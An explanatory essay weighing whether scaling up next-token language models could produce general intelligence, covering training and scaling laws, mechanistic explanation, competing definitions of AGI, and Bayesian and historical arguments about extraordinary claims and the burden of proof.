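# Can Statistical Pattern Learning Lead to General Intelligence? The Proposed Mechanisms and the Burden of Proof

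## The claim, the objection and what would count as an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to produce text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Some researchers think that, with enough computing power and data, this way of learning leads to general intelligence, which is broadly the ability to learn and solve a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Some go further and argue that a good enough predictor of text must develop the kinds of computation that make humans intelligent. Critics reply that nobody has explained how predicting text would bring this about, and that such a large claim needs strong evidence.

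Whether the critics are right depends on facts about the models and on what one accepts as an explanation. Judging either requires some knowledge of how developers train the models.

### Training a language model

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called parameters, and they start out random. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A loss function measures the error, or loss, of this prediction against the token that actually follows, and a learning algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This cycle repeats over a large part of the internet. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point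 out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the answers. After "the cat jumped on the", for example, the correct answer is whatever word the writer put next. Engineers also measure the loss on text kept out of training, to check that the model has done more than memorise.

For language models the loss is the cross-entropy, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

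L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(correct token | the text before it)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token contributes one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, three bits if the probability was one eighth, and zero bits if the probability was 1.

In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent technology writer Gwern Branwen gives a rough account of what a network learns as its loss falls. The loss is measured in bits per character, and a network that guesses blindly starts at 8. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Associations between words (a text that mentions Jefferson may soon mention Washington) bring it a little under 3, and at around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. Branwen estimates that people would score about 0.7 bits on the same task. Late in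 training, the remaining errors add little to the loss. A model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right person, for example, beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. The size of a drop in loss is therefore a poor guide to how much the improvement matters to a reader.

Lower loss can also bring results that developers did not plan. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes an early model that the researcher Alec Radford trained to predict the next character in reviews. The model came to track whether a review was angry or happy, because a review's mood helps to predict its wording.

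All this is pretraining, the first and longest stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward successful outputs. At first, people rewarded the answers they liked, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview by the news site Transformer. Developers now also set tasks, such as writing computer code and mathematical proofs, whose results a program checks automatically. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of that text becomes input for the next, so the model can spread a long calculation over many steps. The overview attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but says that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining.

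The later stages of training complicate the argument for both sides. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), objects that next-token prediction is only one stage of training, and that critics coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for models that had been through little else. Her correction is fair, but it also means that a current system's abilities don't clearly show what prediction alone can do.

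### Two claims about intelligence, two about scaling

The sufficiency claim is that scaling up predictors leads to general intelligence, by whatever internal means. The convergence claim is the stronger claim that scaled-up predictors come to use the same kinds of computation as human intelligence. An example from the philosopher Carl Craver shows how the first could be true without the second. In *When mechanistic models explain*, he mentions that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply. Because log(ab) = log a + log b, laying one length after another gives the product. Such a slide rule is sufficient for multiplication, even though hardly anyone multiplies that way in their head.

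Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define two further claims about scaling. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law as computing power grows. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls. The power law has the form L = a·Cᵏ, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training and k is a negative number. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), which gives a loss of about 1.73 per token at the computing power OpenAI used. A thousand times more computing power would reduce the loss by only 28 per cent, to about 1.24.

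The weak hypothesis could be true and the strong one false. Branwen gives as a reason for doubt that a model's loss might keep falling only because it absorbs more facts and surface regularities, without the model ever reaching anything like abstract reasoning. The reverse is also possible, if each drop in loss brought new abilities but more computing power stopped reducing the loss. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin regard only the weak hypothesis as falsifiable in its present form. Even if the strong hypothesis is true, the sufficiency claim could be false, because new abilities could keep appearing for years and still leave large gaps.

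(Branwen uses the same labels differently. His "strong scaling hypothesis" is close to the sufficiency claim, and his "weak" one is the view, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers must still discover the right algorithms piece by piece.)

Branwen holds that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. But the publication Transformer also quotes him as saying that the "age of scaling" has given way to a new age of research.

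The linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin "stochastic parrot", objects that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to its meaning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data and need explicit symbolic machinery. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says that scaling language models will not by itself reach human-level AI, and he is working on systems that predict abstract states of the world instead of words. Iris van Rooij, a computational cognitive scientist, argues that learning human-like cognition from data is computationally intractable. Marcus and LeCun are recommending a different design, while van Rooij's argument, if it holds, would also count against other designs that learn from data.

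### What a mechanism is

The objection that "nobody has explained how" is a complaint about a missing mechanism. In the philosophy of science, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. The paper's example is the passage of a signal between nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, which drift across the space between them and bind to receptors on the next cell, changing its electrical state. Each step names a thing and what it does. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain how each stage leads to the next, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity.

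Proponents often fill the gap between "low loss" and "general intelligence" with words such as "emerges" or "learns to reason". Craver calls such words filler terms. They mislead only when people forget that they are placeholders for work still to do.

A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce a phenomenon if they existed, while a how-actually model describes the ones that do produce it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a how-possibly account. Branwen pictures a large network as many competing sub-models. Early in training, sub-models that memorise sums do well, because memorising is simple. But the internet holds far more sums than any of them can store, so the memorisers grow too large or predict badly, and eventually the simplest sub-model that fits the data is one that does arithmetic. This account is more informative than saying that arithmetic "emerges", because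 it includes parts, an activity and an order of events. It does not establish that such sub-models exist in GPT-3, or that the same competition would produce planning or scientific judgement.

Accurate predictions do not provide an explanation either. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the electrical impulse of a squid's nerve fibre in great detail. As Craver recounts, they insisted that their model failed as an explanation because they did not know what in the membrane made the equations true. Scaling laws similarly summarise how loss has behaved without identifying the mechanism behind it. Understanding that mechanism would allow anyone forecasting from these laws to identify the conditions under which the pattern would break, which they need to know.

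The sufficiency claim could nevertheless be confirmed without a mechanism if a system plainly had general intelligence, just as doctors knew that aspirin relieved headaches long before anyone knew how. The mechanism matters while the claim is still a forecast. The convergence claim would need a mechanism even then, because it is about how two systems work inside, and only how-actually knowledge of both could confirm it.

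### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying a system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's example was a cash register. Its task is addition, so the total does not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods. It could add in decimal or binary, and either method could run on gears or transistors.

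Next-token prediction is the task a language model is trained to do. Developers choose this task, so it is the best understood fact about the model. The algorithm the model uses to do it is found by training rather than chosen by developers, and is spread across billions of parameters.

Behaviour alone rarely identifies the algorithm behind it, in people or machines. Cognitive scientists long took certain human abilities as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols by rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks with similar behaviour undermine much of that evidence. This removes one reason to think that intelligence needs built-in symbols. It also means that a model's humanlike answers are not enough to show that it reached them as a person would.

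### Alexander's argument about levels

Critics often argue that a language model does not think because it only predicts the next token. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander replies that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the resulting system does.

He starts with humans. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to a theory known as predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. That learning builds a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict how its environment behaves. Nerve cells carry all of this out without the person noticing how. Language models have matching levels. A company takes the place of evolution, next-token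 prediction is the learning process, whatever representations training has built take the place of the world model, and arithmetic takes the place of nerve cell activity. A person working through a sum is not thinking about reproduction, even though selection for reproduction produced the brain that does the sum. Likewise, a model trained for prediction need not contain anything like a tally of which token tends to follow which.

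Alexander supports this with a result from interpretability research, which studies the computations a trained network performs. A team at Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line along a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and makes the necessary comparison by rotating such curves. The instruction to predict the next token does not specify this method.

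Alexander is right to reject the inference "It was shaped for X, so all it does is X." A single case of something doing more than it was shaped to do is enough to refute it, and human evolution is such a case. This holds even if predictive coding turns out to be a poor theory of the brain.

The analogy with evolution is much less useful as a positive account of what happens inside an AI. A program that merely counts how often one word follows another has the same job as Claude, predicting the next word, but contains only a table of counts. The training task therefore doesn't determine whether the algorithm is simple or sophisticated. Alexander writes that the inside of an AI's thinking "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours", but only inspecting the network can support that statement, and the line-break study covers one small skill. He also allows that there will be "some algorithmic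 differences" between people and AIs, and that some of them may be important. A test of the convergence claim has to examine those differences.

The training task can also affect a model's behaviour. Ku and colleagues report experiments by McCoy and others on GPT-4, released in 2023. When the researchers asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. When asked to decode a simple cipher, it succeeded in 51 per cent of cases if the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent if it was an improbable string of words. These figures are for an old model, and Ku and colleagues warn more generally that poor performance may reflect the wording of a question rather than a lack of ability. Still, the accuracy of a counting procedure should not depend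 on how common the answer is in writing. The researchers had predicted this pattern from the training task alone, so the phrase "next-token predictor" is informative about a model, even though it does not describe the model's algorithm.

Some defenders of the older phrase, "stochastic parrots", treat a description of a model's parts as a verdict on the whole, which is the opposite of the mistake Alexander warns against in his critics' name for AI. Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* calls the metaphor close to perfect for what happens inside a model because that process is "math, not magic". A chess program is also math, but knowing that does not tell anyone how well it plays. The forum post *Against LLM Reductionism* argues, more defensibly, that nobody yet knows which advanced abilities can arise from training on next-token prediction, and that confident statements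 about what must or cannot happen inside a model are premature.

### Definitions of general intelligence

The sufficiency claim also depends on what "general intelligence" means. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the competing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them, and by which tasks count.

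OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the test is how well the work gets done, a system could pass by practising almost every paid task during training, however much data that took. This is the version of the sufficiency claim that scaling is most likely to confirm.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and experience. The same system might do badly on that definition, since a skill counts for less if it took an enormous amount of practice. Transformer compares a learner driver in Florida, who needs 50 supervised hours, with the AI that steers Waymo's taxis (not a language model), which has covered more than 200 million miles. Proponents of scaling answer that GPT-3 could quickly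 pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which Branwen took as a sign that scale produces the ability to learn. How impressive this seems depends on whether the hundreds of billions of words in pretraining count as part of the model's experience, as Chollet's definition suggests they do.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which they meant all computable ones. People fall far short of that. Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, conclude that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks on which human survival depended, and so is not general. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen plays chess badly compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replies that they have confused general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could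 learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data.

This dispute affects what the convergence claim implies. If humans count as general, then a network that computed as people do in every relevant respect would be general too, so convergence would imply sufficiency. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that humans are specialists, such a network would also be a specialist.

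## What makes a claim extraordinary, and who has to prove it

People who demand strong evidence for a surprising claim often quote the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous in the late 1970s, but O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, lists versions going back to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters would need "a very extraordinary proof." Whether the maxim counts against the sufficiency claim depends on what "extraordinary" means and how much evidence is enough.

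### From miracles to alien spacecraft

The maxim grew out of arguments about miracles. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748, reprinted 1910), starts from the rule that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He argues that people trust witnesses only because witnesses have usually been right. When a witness reports something that goes against all experience, such as a piece of lead hanging in the air, our experience of truthful witnesses conflicts with our experience of falling lead. We should believe what the stronger evidence supports, but with less confidence than if there were no evidence against it. Hume concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

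Hume also discusses a less drastic case, in which an Indian prince refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly". Frost did not contradict anything the prince had seen, but it was so unlike what he had seen that he needed very strong testimony to believe in it. The prince was wrong about frost, but a person can reasonably doubt a claim that turns out to be true.

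The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) that people sort possible events into classes, and an event seems extraordinary if its class has very few members. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million balls seems extraordinary when all the others are black, but drawing the number 475,813 from an urn of a million numbers seems ordinary, although it is just as improbable, because nobody had put that number in a class of its own. Laplace argued that extraordinary events need stronger proof because a witness may be lying or mistaken, and those explanations become more probable as the event becomes less probable.

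The modern wording comes from sceptics who investigated the paranormal. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi asked for "extraordinary proof" in 1975. Sagan's version appeared in the Washington Post on 16 December 1977, the earliest use reported in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Sagan later applied the maxim to levitation and visits by alien spacecraft. He never defined "extraordinary claims" or "extraordinary evidence", as Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*

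Deming wants to return to what he takes to be Hume's definition, under which a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict it. "Extraordinary evidence" then means an even larger number of observations in the claim's favour. A claim is not extraordinary just because it is new. Billions of falling stones were not evidence that aeroplanes couldn't fly, because stones have no engines or wings. By this standard, the sufficiency claim is not extraordinary either, because nobody has yet built the far larger systems it is about and watched them fail.

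Deming is right that novelty alone is a poor reason for disbelief. But he goes further than Hume, who thought the prince needed very strong testimony for something merely unfamiliar. Deming also holds that earlier failures stop counting against an experiment once a single detail has changed. Every new attempt differs in some detail, so under this rule no failure would ever count against the next attempt.

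### The maxim as arithmetic

Probability theory does not need a sharp line between ordinary and extraordinary claims. It treats the matter as one of degree, using a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

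Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 of being true and then passes a test that false claims pass 1 per cent of the time. Even if true claims always pass, the likelihood ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, so the posterior odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Among 1,001 such claims, one of them true, the true claim passes but so do about ten of the false ones, so a claim that has passed is still probably false.

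If the claim then passes a second, equally good test whose errors are independent of the first's, the odds grow by another factor of 100, to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent.

A second test raises the probability only if its false passes are at least partly independent of the first test's. Suppose two exams test the claim that an AI system can solve unfamiliar problems, and false passes occur because exam questions sometimes leak into the system's training text. If both exams use the same leaked questions, a system that passed the first from memory will also pass the second. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 9 per cent. If only half of the systems that falsely pass the first exam also pass the second, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to about 17 per cent.

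Extraordinary evidence can come from ordinary tests. Someone who wants odds of 10 to 1 before accepting a claim needs a combined likelihood ratio of 10 if the claim starts at even odds, and 10,000 if it starts at 1 to 1,000. Several ordinary tests can together reach 10,000 if they do not share their mistakes. Deming's objection that science has no second type of evidence therefore does not apply to this version of the standard. Merely counting observations is not enough, because a million observations that share one error may be worth little more than one.

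Philosophers disagree about whether Hume's own argument works in Bayesian terms, though the formula holds either way. Earman, in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, found that the Bayesian tools make the argument's structure clearer but do not support Hume's claim that no testimony can establish a miracle. Vanderburgh, writing in *Hume Studies*, replied that Earman misunderstands Hume's theory of knowledge.

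How surprising a claim sounds is an unreliable guide to its prior odds. McMahon's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example that everyone alive inhales a few molecules of Julius Caesar's last breath every minute. This sounds absurd, but it follows from textbook facts and some arithmetic, because a breath contains about as many molecules as there are breaths of air in the atmosphere, and nitrogen stays in the air for a very long time. The claim was therefore not improbable given what chemists already knew. The sufficiency claim would likewise stop seeming strange if somebody could derive it from accepted facts about learning.

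Every step of such a derivation would need to be strong. Laplace warned that errors build up in a chain of merely probable inferences. If a story passes through twenty witnesses who are each 90 per cent reliable, the chance that it arrives intact is below one in eight. An argument with five independent steps, each 80 per cent probable, has a 33 per cent chance of being right at every step. This applies both to arguments that scaling must succeed and to arguments that it must fail.

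The likelihood ratio can be as contentious as the prior odds. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with over a thousand participants, that seemed to show future events affecting people's present responses. *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues) reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods and judged the evidence "weak to nonexistent". *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* (Bem, Utts and Johnson) answered that the critics had assumed an unrealistic prior distribution and that a more reasonable one gave strong evidence. The two sides disagreed about how large an effect to expect if precognition were real, not about how likely precognition was to begin with. This matters because a small effect is weak support for a hypothesis that predicts large ones.

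Vague claims about AI are also hard to test. "Scaling will eventually lead to general intelligence" does not specify what a model of a given size should be able to do next year. Whether a model does well or badly on an exam, the result is almost as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so it doesn't change the odds much. If a proponent names an ability, a date and an amount of computing power in advance, a successful prediction can provide a much larger likelihood ratio, but the proponent risks being plainly wrong.

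### Where the prior comes from

The most common way to set prior odds is to find a reference class, a group of similar cases with known outcomes, and count how often the outcome in question occurred. This is Laplace's sorting into classes, and as with his urns, the result depends on how one sorts the cases.

One reference class is past forecasts about AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Nearly a decade later, radiologists' jobs still showed no sign of disappearing. Anyone who starts from this class will find a new forecast of general AI hard to believe.

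Another class is barriers that people expected to stop AI. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, which many experts had thought was ten years away. A few years later, computers could converse fluently. Given this record, a claim that some remaining barrier will stand is more surprising than a claim that it will fall.

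Laplace had a rule for turning such a record into a probability. If something has happened n times in a row, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). He applied the rule to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day.

In an invented example, ten forecasts have all failed and ten barriers have all fallen. Laplace's rule gives odds of 1 to 11 that the next forecast succeeds and 11 to 1 that the next barrier falls. If both sides then see the same new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, someone who started from the forecasts reaches a probability of about 48 per cent, and someone who started from the barriers reaches about 99 per cent. The first person can reasonably ask for more evidence, while the second can reasonably consider the case made. Each thinks the other has the burden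 of proof, although they agree on how strong the new evidence is.

Neither list is a fair sample. People remember the forecasts that gave a date and missed it, and a list of barriers that AI has overcome leaves out the ones it hasn't. The lists also concern claims other than the one at issue here. Simon was forecasting a date, at a time when programmers wrote most of a program's rules by hand, so his mistake is weak evidence about what a neural network can learn from the internet. We can also learn little from the chess and Go victories about how far text prediction can go, because those programs were not next-token predictors.

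Proponents also point to human brains, which show that matter can be organised to learn a wide range of tasks. Anyone who accepts this should not treat general AI as a miracle in Hume's sense, because nothing in experience shows that only living tissue can learn this way. But evolution and a childhood in the physical world produced the brain, so its existence makes general AI by some route much more believable while adding far less support for text prediction as that route.

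In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a generalised form of Laplace's rule to estimate when AGI might arrive. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored the state of the technology and considered only how long people had been trying to build it, with a starting rate of success chosen by comparison with other ambitious research goals. His central estimate was about an 8 per cent chance by 2036, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent. A claim at 8 per cent, or odds of roughly 1 to 12, needs good evidence, but far less than one at 1 to 1,000. The estimate covers AGI by any method, so the odds that scaled-up text prediction alone will produce it should be lower.

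Laplace himself did not think anyone should rely only on a tally of past sunrises. He added that the odds of another sunrise are "incomparably greater" for a person who understands what governs the days and seasons. Knowledge of how something works is evidence, and a reference class is mostly useful to people who lack that knowledge.

### Who carries the burden

Prior odds determine how much evidence a claim needs, but not who has to supply it. The philosopher and argumentation theorist Douglas Walton tied the burden of proof to the kind of conversation people are having. If one person asserts a claim and the other only doubts it, the burden lies with the person who asserts it, but if they assert opposite claims, both have a burden.

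Walton also took from law the distinction between a burden of proof that stays with one side and one that shifts between sides. In a criminal trial, the prosecution always has to persuade the court that the defendant is guilty, but once it produces a fingerprint, the defence needs to explain it. Similarly, someone who claims that scaling leads to general intelligence always has to make the case for it. If they show that larger models have gained abilities nobody trained them for, a doubter needs to address that result rather than repeat that the claim is extraordinary.

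Someone who says "you haven't shown that it will work" is expressing doubt, while someone who says "it will never work" is making a prediction about every future system of a certain kind, and needs evidence as much as the proponent does. Anyone who puts the chance of success below one in a thousand needs a reason to be that confident of failure.

Truzzi came to think that many of his fellow sceptics had forgotten this. According to a newsletter essay, *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, Truzzi read the maxim very differently from Sagan and the philosopher Paul Kurtz, and the difference led to a major split early in the sceptical movement. In 1987 Truzzi used the term "pseudo-skeptics" for people who deny a claim but accept only the burden of proof that applies to someone who doubts it.

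Both sides of the AI debate are tempted to argue from ignorance, treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it, or a lack of evidence for it as disproof. Walton showed that such arguments are sometimes reasonable. Their strength depends on how likely a search was to find the evidence if it existed. Suppose a house is as likely as not to have termites, and an inspector who would find them nine times in ten finds none. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so the probability of termites falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. If the inspector only glanced from the street and would have noticed them one time in twenty, it falls only to about 49 per cent.

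"Nobody has explained how text prediction could lead to general intelligence, so it can't" is an argument of this kind. It would be strong if researchers would probably have found an explanation by now, had there been one. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that they have an unusual advantage, because mathematics and code specify a neural network completely. But a network may have millions or even trillions of parameters in deeply nested functions, which Nguyen says makes precise analysis very hard. The lack of an explanation is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. "Nobody has proved that scaling has a limit, so it has none" is no better, because a limit could exist long before anyone proved it or reached it.

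Writers on AI have tried to place the burden of proof on both sides. In 1950, Alan Turing placed it on people who said a machine would never be kind, fall in love or learn from experience. He thought they were generalising from the machines they knew, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else. He objected that they had chosen a poor reference class without noticing that they had chosen one.

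Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, challenged the doubters more directly. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he describes asking a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only a couple of them answered. The question is fair to ask anyone who claims to know that progress will be slow, but less fair to ask someone who only doubts that it will be fast. Being unable to name a near-term limit also does not commit anyone to believing in general AI.

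Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, addressed the objection from strangeness in *Forecasting Transformative AI: What's the Burden of Proof?* (2021). Relying partly on Davidson's estimate, he argued that AI transforming the world this century is not so improbable at the outset that only overwhelming evidence could support it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are among those who emphasize the proponents' burden. They complain that the strong scaling hypothesis is not falsifiable in its present form, which amounts to saying that its defenders have not yet stated what evidence would count against it. This complaint is compatible with Karnofsky's argument, because a claim can be reasonably plausible at the outset and still be too vague to test.

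### Whether a claim needs a known mechanism

Some critics ask proponents to explain how scaling would work, in addition to giving evidence that it does. Both true and false claims in the history of science have lacked a known mechanism.

In 1846 about 11 per cent of the mothers in one maternity clinic at the Vienna General Hospital died, against under 3 per cent in the neighbouring clinic, where midwives worked instead of medical students. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the hospital, made the staff of the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 its death rate was 1.3 per cent. Semmelweis thought that the students had been carrying particles to the mothers from the corpses they dissected. The germ theory of disease was still years from acceptance, and many doctors rejected his conclusion. They should have given his evidence more weight, because he had changed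 one thing and the death rate had then fallen.

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Wegener suggested forces that might have moved the continents, but the physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, after surveys had shown the sea floor spreading outwards from mid-ocean ridges.

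The historian Naomi Oreskes disputes the view that a missing mechanism held back the true theory of continental drift for fifty years. She argues that American geologists rejected drift largely because it clashed with their ideas of good scientific method. Geologists had accepted other phenomena, such as the ice ages, before they knew the cause, she points out, and Arthur Holmes had suggested by the end of the 1920s that slow currents in the hot rock below might carry the continents. The evidence that eventually persuaded geologists was also mainly evidence that the sea floor had moved, and they went on arguing about what drives the plates.

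Cold fusion, by contrast, was not confirmed. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at about room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Known fusion reactions producing that much heat would also have released enough neutrons to kill the people in the room. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed.

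Deming uses cold fusion as an example of a claim that was not extraordinary, because nobody had run the same experiment many times and seen it fail. But physicists already knew a good deal about how these nuclei fuse, and that knowledge applied to the new apparatus too. Fleischmann and Pons were in a worse position than Semmelweis, who had no accepted mechanism, because the accepted mechanism of fusion predicted a result they did not get.

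In 2007, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis. The thesis is that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may be due to chance or to a third factor that causes both, while a known mechanism may be too weak to matter, or another mechanism may cancel it out.

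Critics cite cases like those of Semmelweis and aspirin, in which good evidence of an effect came before anyone knew the mechanism. Defenders reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. This answers the objection, but the requirement may then add nothing to the demand for a good experiment, because a large and careful experiment that rules out chance and other causes is already evidence that some mechanism exists.

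Trusting a plausible mechanism has also led to mistakes in medicine. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they reasonably believed lead to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but around 1990 a large American trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

Under these standards, the lack of a full mechanism is not a serious obstacle to the claim that scaling has caused language models to gain abilities, because developers can test it much as Semmelweis tested handwashing, by training similar models of different sizes and comparing them. The claim that much further scaling will produce general intelligence is harder to support, because nobody has observed that effect and the evidence comes from smaller models. Semmelweis measured deaths in the clinic whose practice he had changed, whereas this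 claim is like using the result at one dose to predict the result at a dose thousands of times larger.

Knowing the mechanism matters most for this kind of extrapolation. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, observes that reliable technology has usually followed from theory, whereas AI has made remarkable progress with little understanding of why its methods work. Researchers do know some regularities, such as that performance tends to improve with more computing power. But he argues that such regularities typically hold only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which applies both to a falling object on Earth and to the Moon in its orbit. If he is right, there is good reason to be very uncertain about systems far beyond current models, though not to dismiss what current models can already do.

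### Believing and acting

A person can think a claim improbable and still have good reason to prepare in case it is true. Most people who insure a house do not expect it to burn down. A precaution is worth taking when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost. Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance and would cost 1,000 units. The expected loss is 10 units, so a precaution that costs 5 and prevents the whole loss is worth taking. A large possible loss does not justify a precaution that does too little to reduce it. If this one prevented only a fifth of the loss, it would save 2 units on average, which is less than the 5 it costs.

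In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that such considerations enter science too. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we should demand much more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

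Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and answered that settling on a probability is also a decision about when the evidence is good enough. Heather Douglas later extended Rudner's argument to choices made earlier in research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, pathologists had to decide how to classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue. Counting doubtful cases as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a real danger.

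Douglas limits this role for values. The consequences of error may affect how much evidence a person demands, but they are not themselves evidence. Neither the danger of general AI nor the money investors would earn from it is evidence that it will arrive.

Much of the public argument about the burden of proof in AI is about what should be done. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, and one can support it without believing that scaling will succeed.

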